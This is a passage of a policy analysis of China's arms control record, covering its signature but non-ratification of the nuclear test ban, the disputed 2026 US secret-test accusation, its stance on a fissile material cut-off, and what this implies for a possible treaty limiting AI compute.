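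Zhang rates the "535" as about 80 per cent as efficient as the W88, the most advanced American strategic warhead, and the "5×5" as 90 per cent as efficient as the W76, another American submarine warhead. China designed both for its modern mobile intercontinental missiles, the DF-31 and DF-41. One of its leading weapons designers described a test in 1996 as "a great spanning leap".

Schneider, a former Pentagon official, wants the United States to resume testing and believes that China kept testing in secret. Washington officially made the same charge in February 2026, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it groundless. Schneider has a strong incentive to make Chinese progress look alarming, but the weights and yields he cites come from Zhang (2025), *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications*, and they fit what Medalia inferred from the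 test sites. Zhang also concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than most analysts had thought.

If Zhang's figures are right, the gap in results was much smaller than the 23-to-1 gap in tests. China had copied the route of earlier nuclear powers with far fewer explosions. It stopped with less variety and less data than the United States, and perhaps with less confidence in how its warheads would age. But it had learned enough to put several light warheads on one missile, and the ban did not stop it from building more of them. Schneider even argues that the end of testing froze American warhead development rather than China's, because the Americans stopped improving their warheads in 1992 while China kept going. His argument relies on the alleged secret tests, but it is partly true without them, because China kept testing for nearly four years after the Americans stopped.

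### Why China signed

CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which Zou wrote while visiting Stanford University, gives several reasons for China's decision to sign. China had long supported abolishing nuclear weapons, wanted to keep up with "the trend of the modern world", and needed a peaceful neighbourhood for economic growth, its first priority. The report also describes the text as balanced on the whole and the best that the negotiators could have got. Zou took part in the negotiations, so she is a good witness to what the delegation fought for. She is a less reliable witness to why the leadership agreed, because she was a serving officer writing for Americans and most of her reasons would fit equally well in an official speech. She is more revealing when she writes that China "had established an effective nuclear force for self-defense", which is close to saying that it already had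 what it needed.

Many Western analysts also thought China signed because its designs were good enough, and the timing supports this view. China sped up its tests when a ban came into sight, helped to delay the treaty until 1996, and began a moratorium the day after its last explosion. Bellamy, the defence correspondent of the *Independent*, reported in 1995 that Western specialists saw no contradiction between the tests and China's commitment to a ban, because China was using its last opportunity to test. The CIA asked in 1994 and again in 1995 whether delays in the test programme would affect China's willingness to join.

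China's leaders in those years wanted little from their nuclear weapons, so they could accept permanently inferior test data much more easily than leaders who hoped to catch up with the superpowers. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials had cancelled two types of battlefield warhead and decided not to deploy a working neutron bomb. They also did not pay to ensure that China's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States. Mao had earlier compared an arms race with the superpowers to a beggar competing with a king over treasures.

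The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston showed in the mid-1990s that a number of Chinese strategists favoured "limited deterrence", in which nuclear weapons would help to deter conventional wars and control escalation as well as answer a nuclear attack. This strategy would require more varied and more accurate weapons, and so probably more tests. The ban must have looked premature to these strategists.

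Johnston therefore regarded the signature as a real sacrifice that needed a different explanation. In his book *Social States* (2008), he argued that China signed because of social pressure, since nobody had paid it to sign or threatened it with serious punishment for refusing. As more governments came to support the ban, a state that wanted to be seen as a responsible great power gained more approval by joining and attracted more blame by staying out.

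The bargaining in Geneva fits fairly well with the idea that China concedes when it is isolated. China gave way on peaceful nuclear explosions, where it was alone, and on no first use, which the other four nuclear powers opposed. It held firm on the terms for entry into force, where Britain and Russia sided with it, and on inspections, where India, Israel and Pakistan shared its suspicions. But China would have made the same choices if it had simply given up what mattered least to it. It had never used peaceful nuclear explosions, while intrusive inspections could have exposed secrets that its small arsenal depended on.

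Concern for its image only partly explains why China signed. Condemnation did not stop China from testing. After its May 1995 test, Japan threatened to cut grant aid to China, a modest but material penalty, and China tested three more times. If reputation had been its main concern, China could have stopped testing in 1993 and been praised for it then.

China stopped testing when it did more because it had met its technical needs than because of social pressure, but social pressure better explains why it signed the treaty. China had shown with the 1963 treaty that it could obey a ban without joining it. In 1996 it could have finished its tests, declared a moratorium and stayed outside with India, which would have kept every option open. But it would then have been the only recognised nuclear power outside a treaty that 158 governments had just endorsed, and Beijing was no longer willing to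 be that isolated. China also had a self-interested reason to sign, since a ban it helped to write might hold back India's hydrogen bomb and the next generation of American warheads.

Signing also constrained China less than being fully bound would have. China had insisted on a rule that the treaty would not take full effect until 44 listed states, including India and China itself, had ratified it. India had already said that it would not ratify, and China still has not done so.

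## Thirty years without ratifying the test ban

China was the second country to sign the CTBT, after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years later, neither has ratified it. China has lived with having conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States, but it has never confirmed that arrangement by ratifying the treaty. How much its signature shows about its willingness to accept an inferior position therefore depends on why it has not ratified.

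### Forty-four ratifications

The CTBT will take effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it. These are the states that took part in the Geneva negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. China, Britain and Russia had wanted a guarantee that all of them would be bound before the treaty took effect, but this requirement also lets any one of them hold up the treaty for everyone else.

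Nine of the 44 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect are missing. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists six of these states as signatories: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but its parliament withdrew the ratification in October 2023, blaming two decades of American inaction.

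Outside the list of 44, support is close to universal. The treaty organisation in Vienna, CTBTO (2026), counted 178 ratifications in February 2026, and Tonga ratified in July. The organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

US ratification looks further away than it did a few years ago. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against the annual UN resolution on the treaty, explaining that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

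### From ratification to "preparatory work"

At first China seemed likely to ratify the treaty. In March 1999 President Jiang Zemin told the Conference on Disarmament that his government would soon send it to the National People's Congress, and by 2000 it had done so. Meanwhile, on 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 senators voting for it, 19 short of the two thirds it needed. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to try again but never brought it to a vote.

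The Chinese legislature has never voted on the test ban treaty. In a November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that China supports the treaty's early entry into force and has "promoted domestic preparatory work for its implementation". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from April, was slightly more positive, reporting "significant progress" in these preparations. Neither passage describes the preparations or mentions ratification by China or a vote in the legislature. In 1999 the government was promising to submit the treaty for approval, but it now promises to prepare to carry it out, which has no obvious end point.

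### What binds China and what does not

China has signed but not ratified the CTBT, so its only legal obligation under the treaty is not to defeat its purpose. A nuclear explosion would almost certainly breach that obligation. Ratifying now would add little, because the Vienna Convention places the same duty on a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a lawyer could argue that this condition is no longer met. Only entry into force would make the ban itself binding, and even then China could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

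Everything else China does under the treaty is voluntary in practice. Its testing moratorium is a promise it could quickly withdraw. China also pays the second-largest contribution to the treaty organisation, but contributions roughly follow UN dues, so the ranking mostly reflects the size of its economy.

The monitoring stations are a better sign of commitment, because they collect data on Chinese territory for an international body. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory that analyses radioactive particles. It says it has built all of them except an infrasound station in Beijing, which would detect the low-frequency sound of distant explosions but still has no site. The international body must certify each facility before it counts as a full part of the network. It certified the first Chinese station in December 2016, two decades after China signed the treaty. By April 2026 it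 had certified six of China's 12 facilities, with work on two more under way, compared with 307 of 337 worldwide.

### The accusation of a secret test

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the American under-secretary of state for arms control accused China of breaking its nuclear testing moratorium. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said the Chinese army had hidden its tests because it knew they violated test ban commitments.

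In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. The 2026 speech was the first direct U.S. accusation, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site. He described the signal as typical of a single explosion and unlike an earthquake or mining blast.

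The treaty organisation's data neither support nor refute this charge. Its network detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, though the location of such faint events is uncertain. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above. These events were far below that, so the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the region. Its balance of waves was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could not confirm or refute the charge.

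The network's threshold matters because a state can muffle a test by exploding the device in the middle of a large underground cavity. This method, known as decoupling, spreads the pressure over the cavity walls, so less of the energy shakes the ground. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that decoupling had cut the apparent yield of one explosion in a salt dome by a factor of 70. The study put the factor at 20 to 40 in hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur.

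Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* puts the 2020 event at about five tons, while Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports an American claim of ten tons. If these figures describe the strength of the signal, and China muffled the explosion in a rock cavity, the real yield would have been between 100 and 400 tons.

Whether China would have gained anything depends on that difference. According to the 2012 study, tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs and prove compact weapons, knowledge that a test ban denies to a latecomer. *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) reports from an earlier academy study that tests below ten tons reveal little about new designs, especially to a country with China's experience.

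It is hard to say how credible the accusation is. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, PISM (2026), takes the lack of dispute from members of Congress with access to the intelligence as a sign of high confidence, although the assessments date from the Biden administration. But the accusation was also useful to the accusers. DiNanno raised it while explaining why President Trump had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, and by August 2026 Yeaw was citing suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations for American ones, according to Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. The public evidence is consistent with either a small nuclear test or no nuclear test.

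China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the charge the day it was made, and on 23 February he told the conference that China had "never conducted any activities in violation of the CTBT" (full text in Shen (2026), *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*). Chinese officials did not offer another explanation for the seismic events. They also could not consistently argue that a very small explosion would be allowed, since China itself had demanded in Geneva a ban without any threshold.

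An inspection soon after June 2020 might have settled the matter. The treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and China and the United States are both among the nine states that must still ratify it for that to happen.

### Meetings without inspectors

American and Chinese officials discussed the allegation. Yeaw's delegation met the Chinese one in Geneva on 24 February, WTOP reported. In September the Wall Street Journal revealed that the two governments had been holding quiet talks on China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. The talks took place on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to a summary of the story by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. The Americans pressed for answers, and the Chinese denied having tested. Both sides agreed to meet again in October. The talks covered reducing risks and finding new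 ways to verify, and no arms control treaty was under discussion.

On 6 October CNN reported that the two sides had also discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, including American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and that China had first raised the idea (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). Three days later senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had proposed no such thing. Perhaps a Chinese official suggested the visits informally and his superiors disowned the idea once it was in the news. The contacts were preliminary, as the Chinese news site Guancha stressed in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). The same article mentions that in March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a long-retired nuclear plant in Chongqing.

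Visits would be more useful if the visitors could measure radiation. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. These use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the treaty permits them. Neutron measurements could show that no such reaction took place. Kimball also proposes extra monitoring stations on or near the old test sites, so that the network could detect smaller explosions. Neither measure requires ratification, and in May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on measures of this kind among the five recognised nuclear powers.

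Those five met in New York in the week of 5 October and published nothing about the meeting. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the charge against China at a public event there. Several diplomats described the event to Arms Control Today as "confrontational". The American mission had advertised it by claiming that the norm against testing was an illusion.

### Why China has not ratified

Chinese officials explain their delay by pointing to the American one, and the argument has some force. If China ratified alone, it would accept tighter limits than the United States, which has conducted 1,030 tests to China's 45 and whose president has since ordered a return to testing. The timing also fits, since China's progress towards ratification petered out after the Senate vote.

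Other nuclear powers did not wait for the United States to ratify. Britain and France ratified in April 1998, before the US Senate voted, and Russia did so in June 2000, eight months after the Senate rejected the treaty. China did not ratify even in the three years before that vote, when the United States still looked likely to join. Whether China would follow an American ratification is unknown, because the United States has never ratified.

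A more suspicious view is that China wants to keep the option of testing again. Satellite images have shown new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and new warheads might one day need new tests. If the American accusation is true, China has already tested again.

The trouble with this view is that ratifying would hardly stop China from leaving the treaty later. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 with few consequences. Ratification had not protected Russia from suspicion either, since the United States accused it of secret low-yield tests in 2019. And because India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the treaty would still not be in force if China ratified, so China could win praise without facing inspectors. That it has not done so suggests that somebody in Beijing does value the freedom that remains without ratification, perhaps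 because withdrawing a ratification is more conspicuous than ending a moratorium. China may also want something to offer if Washington ever becomes willing to ratify.

Domestic inertia probably explains much of the delay. No law sets a deadline for the legislature's Standing Committee, other countries seldom press China to ratify, and the armed forces have no reason to hurry. But the legislature can move quickly when the leadership wants it to. It approved accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty within five months of Li Peng's announcement in 1991. Inertia can therefore explain the delay only because no leader has asked for ratification.

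The most likely explanation combines these. The Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 gave Beijing a good reason to stop moving toward ratification, and nothing since has given it a good reason to resume. The freedom to test, which China kept by accident, has also become more valuable as its arsenal has grown and the American commitment has weakened, though the evidence for this part is mostly circumstantial. On this account, China was willing to stop testing while its arsenal was weaker, but not to make that legally binding while the United States remained free to test.

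### What a signed but unratified compute treaty would be worth

The CTBT shows that a treaty can matter without entering into force. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, and signatures backed by moratoriums were enough to achieve this. A compute treaty might similarly restrain countries that had signed but not yet ratified it.

A compute quota that China signed but did not ratify would be harder to keep than the test ban. Nuclear tests are rare, easy to detect and no longer urgent for China, whereas a quota would require it to keep turning down chips that its companies and armed forces want, every year, without being legally bound to the number. A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose would be a weak restraint, because a state that had bought too many chips could claim that it would switch them off when the quota took effect,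 while a nuclear test cannot be undone. The state would also have a reason to buy chips early, as China had a reason to test seven more times before the 1996 deadline.

Cheating on a compute quota would also be harder to detect than a large nuclear test, which seismic stations in other countries can pick up. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and its power supply roughly indicates its size, but neither shows how many chips are inside or what they are doing. If the inspection rules had to wait for ratification, the first serious accusation would probably end like the one about a nuclear test in June 2020, with two governments contradicting each other and no agreed way to establish the facts.

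Delay would also do more damage to a compute quota than to a test ban. A ban on nuclear explosions still means the same thing after thirty years, but a quota set as a number of today's chips could be out of date within three years.

Drafting could solve some of these problems. The treaty could take effect once the states with quotas had ratified it, so that no outsider could block it as India blocked the CTBT. International law also allows states to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign, and the parties could apply inspections and chip declarations this way. The CTBT left inspections until later. But no drafting can remove the need for 67 votes in the US Senate, and a Senate that rejected a compute treaty would give Beijing the same reason to wait that it has had since 1999.

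## The proposed ban on making more fissile material for weapons

Governments have discussed a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) since 1993 without negotiating a text, so China has had nothing to sign or refuse. Its record consists of its statements and what it has done at its nuclear plants. China says it supports a ban, and as far as outsiders can tell, it stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons in about 1987. But it has never announced that it stopped, and it now has reactors that could make plutonium for weapons again.

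### How a production ban caps an arsenal

Every nuclear warhead contains fissile material, which a state has to make. Reactors make plutonium when the uranium inside them absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope that fissions easily, usually to about 90 per cent for weapons. Most modern warheads use plutonium in the first stage, often with uranium in the second.

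A production ban lets each state keep the fissile material it already has, and that stock hardly shrinks because plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Once all of it is in warheads, the state can build another only by dismantling an old one or by designing warheads that need less material. The ban therefore eventually limits how many warheads each state can have, and the limit depends on how much material the state made before the ban.

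Those ceilings would be very unequal. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), Russia had about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025, the United States had 38.4 tonnes and China had about 3 tonnes. At 4 kg a warhead, a common assumption, that is enough for 22,000 Russian warheads, 9,600 American ones and fewer than 800 Chinese ones. Under a cut-off, Russia could still increase its current stockpile of usable warheads fivefold, and the United States could more than double its own. Building that many would take both countries many years, but the treaty would not prevent it. China, which has about 620 warheads, could add fewer than 200.

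The United States and Russia have also set aside plutonium as surplus to their weapons programmes. The American surplus is 49.4 tonnes, most of it still in the form of weapon components. Russia pledged in 2010 to keep 25 tonnes of plutonium from old weapons out of military use, but it formally left that agreement in October 2025. A treaty that banned only future production would not cover this material.

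### How many warheads China's plutonium would allow

The Chinese government has never published the size of its stock of weapons plutonium. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, estimated it at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. He used the histories of China's two plutonium reactors, at Jiuquan in Gansu province and Guangyuan in Sichuan, to estimate how much heat each had produced. Plutonium output is roughly proportional to heat, which gave him a total of 3.4 tonnes. He subtracted up to 240 kg because the reactors had also made tritium, the form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's first stage. He also subtracted 160 kg for processing losses and 200 kg for about 38 nuclear tests at 5 kg each.

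Zhang's 2010 estimate was only 1.8 tonnes. He raised it after Chinese publications gave the design power of each reactor as 600 megawatts, not the roughly 250 that analysts had assumed. The biggest remaining uncertainty is how fast China wound down production in the 1980s. Zhang assumed that the reactors ran at about half their 1979 rate, and other plausible assumptions would change the total by up to 560 kg in either direction.

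The amount of plutonium in a Chinese warhead is also secret. *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi 2025), written for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, assumes 3 to 4 kg. The table shows Zhang's low, central and high estimates divided by amounts in that range.

| Weapons plutonium | Warheads at 3 kg each | Warheads at 3.5 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 tonnes | 767 | 657 | 575 |
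| 2.9 tonnes | 967 | 829 | 725 |
| 3.5 tonnes | 1,167 | 1,000 | 875 |

The lowest result, 575, is below the 620 warheads that *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates China has. If that estimate is right, China must have more than 2.3 tonnes of plutonium or use less than 4 kg a warhead. The estimate is also uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues could match the US Defense Department's total to the missiles they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos.

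These results are totals, so they include the warheads China has already built. Kobayashi instead treats the 2.9 tonnes as unused material, enough for 725 to 965 additional warheads, and wonders why the estimate has not fallen while the arsenal has grown. It has probably not fallen because it covers plutonium inside warheads as well as in storage, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) makes clear. When China builds a warhead, it moves a few kilograms from storage into the warhead, and the total stays the same. On the central estimate, China could therefore add only about 100 to 350 warheads to its present 620.

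The US Defense Department expects China to have 1,000 or more warheads by 2030. At 4 kg of plutonium each, they would take at least 4 tonnes, more than Zhang's highest estimate of China's stock. At 3 kg each, they could take as little as 3 tonnes, which China may well have. Kristensen and colleagues think the existing stock could support about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade but not a much larger arsenal. The Defense Department wrote in 2024 that China would probably have to start making new plutonium this decade. It had earlier projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would take 4.5 to 6 tonnes, but its reports have not included that forecast since 2023.

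Some American estimates of the stock are much higher. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, cites several to argue that a shortage of material cannot explain the recent slowdown in Chinese warhead production. In 2021, John Swegle and Christopher Yeaw gave an estimate of 860 to 1,300 plutonium warheads. Yeaw is now the American official accusing China of secret nuclear tests. At 4 kg each, 1,300 warheads would require 5.2 tonnes of plutonium, nearly twice Zhang's figure. Another estimate, from 2019, allows for 3,878 warheads.

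China could in principle use uranium to make up for a shortage of plutonium. Zhang estimates that it has 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, give or take 3. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official quoted by Schneider, thought designs using uranium alone or mixed with plutonium could at least double the number of warheads. But uranium warheads tend to be heavier, and China developed its light modern warheads before it stopped testing in 1996. Kristensen and colleagues think significantly different designs would probably require new explosive tests. The test ban therefore makes it harder for China to get around a plutonium limit by using uranium.

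### From the Shannon mandate to deadlock

The UN General Assembly called for a cut-off treaty in 1993. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, which was still negotiating the test ban, agreed to open talks on the basis of a report by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon. The Shannon mandate called for a non-discriminatory, multilateral and effectively verifiable treaty. It did not settle whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, but it let governments raise the question during the talks. According to Zhang (2002), *FMCT and PAROS*, governments then argued for three years about the scope of the talks and their link to disarmament, did not agree to convene a committee until August 1998, and soon stopped talking because the conference failed to renew the committee's mandate.

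China was a large part of the next deadlock. It wanted the conference to negotiate a treaty against weapons in outer space alongside the cut-off, and the United States refused. Zhang, writing in 2002, explained China's position by its worries about American missile defence and plans for weapons in space. A country with few warheads must expect to lose some in a first strike, and missile defences could then stop some of the rest. It could compensate by building more warheads, but a cut-off would eventually prevent that. China feared that it would have to stop adding to its plutonium stock while the United States remained free to improve its defences.

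In August 2003 China softened the demand, accepting a compromise under which the conference would discuss outer space without committing to negotiate a treaty on it. The talks still did not start, partly because the American government announced in 2004 that nobody could effectively verify a cut-off. President Obama reversed that position in 2009, and in May of that year China joined the consensus when the conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations on the cut-off treaty.

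Pakistan then blocked the programme. Its rival India had more fissile material and had won an exemption in 2008 from the international rules on nuclear trade. The exemption let India buy uranium abroad for its power stations and keep more of its own for weapons. Pakistan argued that a ban on new production alone would make India's lead permanent. The conference works by consensus, so one country's objection was enough. China has not had to decide since then whether it would make the same complaint about the United States.

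China has added conditions to its support for a fissile material cut-off treaty since 2010. That year, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Negotiation on the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* called for an early treaty based on a balanced programme of work acceptable to all, but did not specify who must take part. In May 2025 the ministry called for a treaty with the participation of "all key parties". The State Council Information Office's white paper of November 2025 made China's support conditional on the Shannon mandate, a balanced programme of work and "the universal participation of all key stakeholders". It also described the Conference on Disarmament as the only appropriate forum. Ambassador Shen Jian repeated these terms in Geneva in 2026, in *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*.

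Outer space is still among China's conditions. In April 2026 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the prevention of an arms race in space alongside the cut-off treaty among the subjects that a balanced programme should cover. That is milder than demanding a space treaty at the same time, but it leaves China with grounds to reject a programme it finds unbalanced. China also remains worried about missile defence, and the white paper criticises at length Golden Dome, the new American missile defence project.

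The white paper does not name the key stakeholders, but a list without India and Pakistan would make little sense. Both are still producing fissile material for weapons or naval reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. China has a reasonable security interest in binding India, and it took the same position in the test ban talks. That requirement delayed the test ban treaty's entry into force, but here it could keep negotiations from starting. By insisting that talks take place in the Conference on Disarmament, China also protects Pakistan's veto, since other governments could avoid it only by negotiating elsewhere.

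The conference remains stuck. In 2025 it set up five subsidiary bodies to discuss its agenda, but they could not agree on substantive reports, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025) acknowledges.

### A halt that China never declared

China stopped making fissile material for weapons to save money and redirect its nuclear industry, and arms control seems to have had little to do with it. Zhang's 2017 history traces the decision to the economic reforms of December 1978, when Deng Xiaoping judged that no large world war was likely for twenty years. After 1981 the government cut investment in nuclear plants and told the industry to find civilian work. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou probably stopped making weapons uranium in 1980, and a second plant, at Heping in Sichuan, did so in 1987. In August 1987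 a State Council meeting chaired by Vice-Premier Li Peng decided to close the Jiuquan reactor, stop military reprocessing there and keep the site for civilian reprocessing.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France also stopped production and declared that they had. China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not declared a moratorium, according to the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2022), an American disarmament group. In August 2022, the draft final document of a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference called for a voluntary halt until governments had negotiated a cut-off treaty. The Chinese delegation opposed the passage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, and the drafters removed it. The document would not have been legally binding, and Russia then blocked it over the war in Ukraine.

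China's small stock probably explains most of the difference. The Americans and Russians made their declarations when they were dismantling thousands of warheads and had far more plutonium than they could use, so they did not expect to need more. China might later need more, especially if American missile defences improved. Without a declaration, it could keep its reactors closed for as long as it liked and still reopen them without breaking a promise.

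A declared moratorium would also have drawn attention to any later change at China's plants. China accepted that drawback for nuclear tests in 1996, but only after finishing the tests it most wanted. Restarting plutonium production would be easier to hide than a large test, because it could happen inside a civilian programme.

### Plants that could end the halt

A breeder reactor can produce more plutonium than it uses. Fast neutrons escape from its core into a surrounding layer of uranium, called the blanket, and turn some of that uranium into plutonium. If operators take the blanket out after a short time, the plutonium is very pure, which makes it well suited to warheads. China has built two such reactors, both CFR-600s, at Xiapu in Fujian province.

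Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimate in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that one CFR-600 could make 130 to 165 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. They got the higher figure by halving the 330 kg a year planned for France's Superphénix, which was twice as powerful, and the lower one by scaling up a smaller Japanese reactor. At 4 kg per warhead, China's two reactors could supply 65 to 80 warheads a year. To reach 1,000 such warheads, China would need about 1.1 tonnes of plutonium beyond Zhang's central estimate, which the two reactors could make in three to four years of full production. Reaching 1,500 would take nine to twelve years.

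The reactors are only just starting up. Zhang (2026) reports from Chinese sources that the first joined the electricity grid in early 2024 and later passed a week-long test at full power. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, though no official has announced it, and could join the grid in 2027. Thermal images from October are consistent with the second reactor running, but the two share an outlet for cooling water, so the heat could come from the first. Even if the first reactor had run at full power since early 2024, it would have made less than half a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium by now. Any rise to 1,000 warheads by 2030 will therefore depend mainly on plutonium made before 1987.

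China says its breeder reactors are civilian. The US Defense Department believes China intends to use them and their associated plants to make warhead material, and reports that China classed one of them, the CFR-600, as a "national defense investment project". Some experts say breeders are a very inefficient way to make weapons plutonium. Albright and colleagues disagree, arguing that the plutonium would be a cheap by-product of generating electricity.

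The main legal obstacle is the 2018 agreement under which Russia supplied enriched uranium fuel for the first reactor. It bars military use of anything China produces with Russian materials or technology. Albright and colleagues note that the agreement covers only one reactor, and they doubt that Russia would enforce it while depending on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine. An industry source has since told Zhang that the second reactor also runs on Russian fuel. If so, the legal gap is probably smaller than they feared, but the doubt about enforcement remains.

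China is also separating much more plutonium from used fuel from its civilian nuclear power stations. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, concludes from satellite images of steam that a new plant in Gansu had started operating by mid-2025. At full capacity it would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year. A second plant of the same size is complete, and China is building a third. An older pilot plant may already have separated 4 to 5 tonnes, more than China's military stock.

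Most of this plutonium would make poor warhead material. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years builds up other plutonium isotopes, which make a warhead harder to design and less reliable. Albright and colleagues think China is unlikely to use this plutonium in weapons. The plants matter for weapons mainly because they could also process breeder blankets. They also make the programme harder for outsiders to judge, since China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after declaring 40.9 kg for the end of 2016. According to Kobayashi, it is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to have stopped.

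The old military reactor at Guangyuan is a less likely source. Zhang writes that its decommissioning began after 1990, but Albright and colleagues found signs of heat and maintenance there over the past decade. They suggest that it may have run again or that China may be preparing to run it, but they call this highly uncertain.

Uranium enrichment has grown even faster than reprocessing. Zhang expects China's capacity to reach about 14.4 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year by late 2026 or 2027. Producing all of China's weapons uranium took about 3.4 million units over more than twenty years, so the expanded capacity could in principle do the same work in about three months. But the expansion closely matches what China will need for the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power it plans to have by 2030. It is impossible to tell from capacity figures whether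 a programme is civilian or military, so a cut-off treaty would need inspectors inside these plants.

Nobody has shown publicly that China has resumed producing fissile material for weapons. In *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021), Swegle and Yeaw knew of no open information that it had, although their estimate of the old stock was high. The International Panel on Fissile Materials leaves China off its latest list of countries producing such material. The Federation of American Scientists judged from the Pentagon's 2025 report that China could not yet make plutonium in large quantities. That may change as the second breeder reactor starts up.

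### Whether China means it

For more than thirty years China apparently made no new weapons material, although the United States had about thirteen times as much plutonium and no treaty required China to stop. This halt is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because China gave up little by stopping while it wanted few warheads. In 2020 the US Defense Department put the Chinese arsenal in the low 200s, which would have used less than a tonne of plutonium at 4 kg a warhead. China had at least as much again in reserve, so it could double and then nearly treble its arsenal without reopening a reactor.

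Supporting the treaty has committed China to even less, because Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009. A moratorium on production is a better test, since China could declare one without Pakistan's consent. It has refused for years. China could fairly object that nobody can verify a moratorium and that one limited to the five recognised nuclear powers would leave India free to produce. But its moratorium on nuclear testing has the same two weaknesses, and China cites that moratorium as proof of good faith. The refusal suggests China wants to keep the option of making more material.

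China may also be waiting until it has enough fissile material. Tong Zhao, then a researcher at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, gave some support to this view in the House of Lords International Relations Committee's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear disarmament* (2019). He expected China to keep supporting talks on a ban, but thought it very unlikely to join further treaties that would significantly restrict capabilities it considered important. He said many Chinese experts believed China needed forces equal or similar to those of its negotiating partners to get a fair deal. A ban would also restrict China more now that its arsenal has grown. Assuming 4 kg of fissile material per warhead, a ban in 2020 would have left China room to build roughly 500 more warheads, while a ban today would leave room for about 100.

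China finished its nuclear tests before it signed the test ban, so it might likewise accept a ban on making fissile material for weapons once its breeder reactors have run for several years. But the evidence for this is circumstantial. China adopted its policy of reprocessing civilian fuel in 1983, long before its nuclear build-up, and its breeders could be for civilian use, as it says. It could also decide that 700 to 1,000 warheads are enough, and a ban would then restrict it very little.

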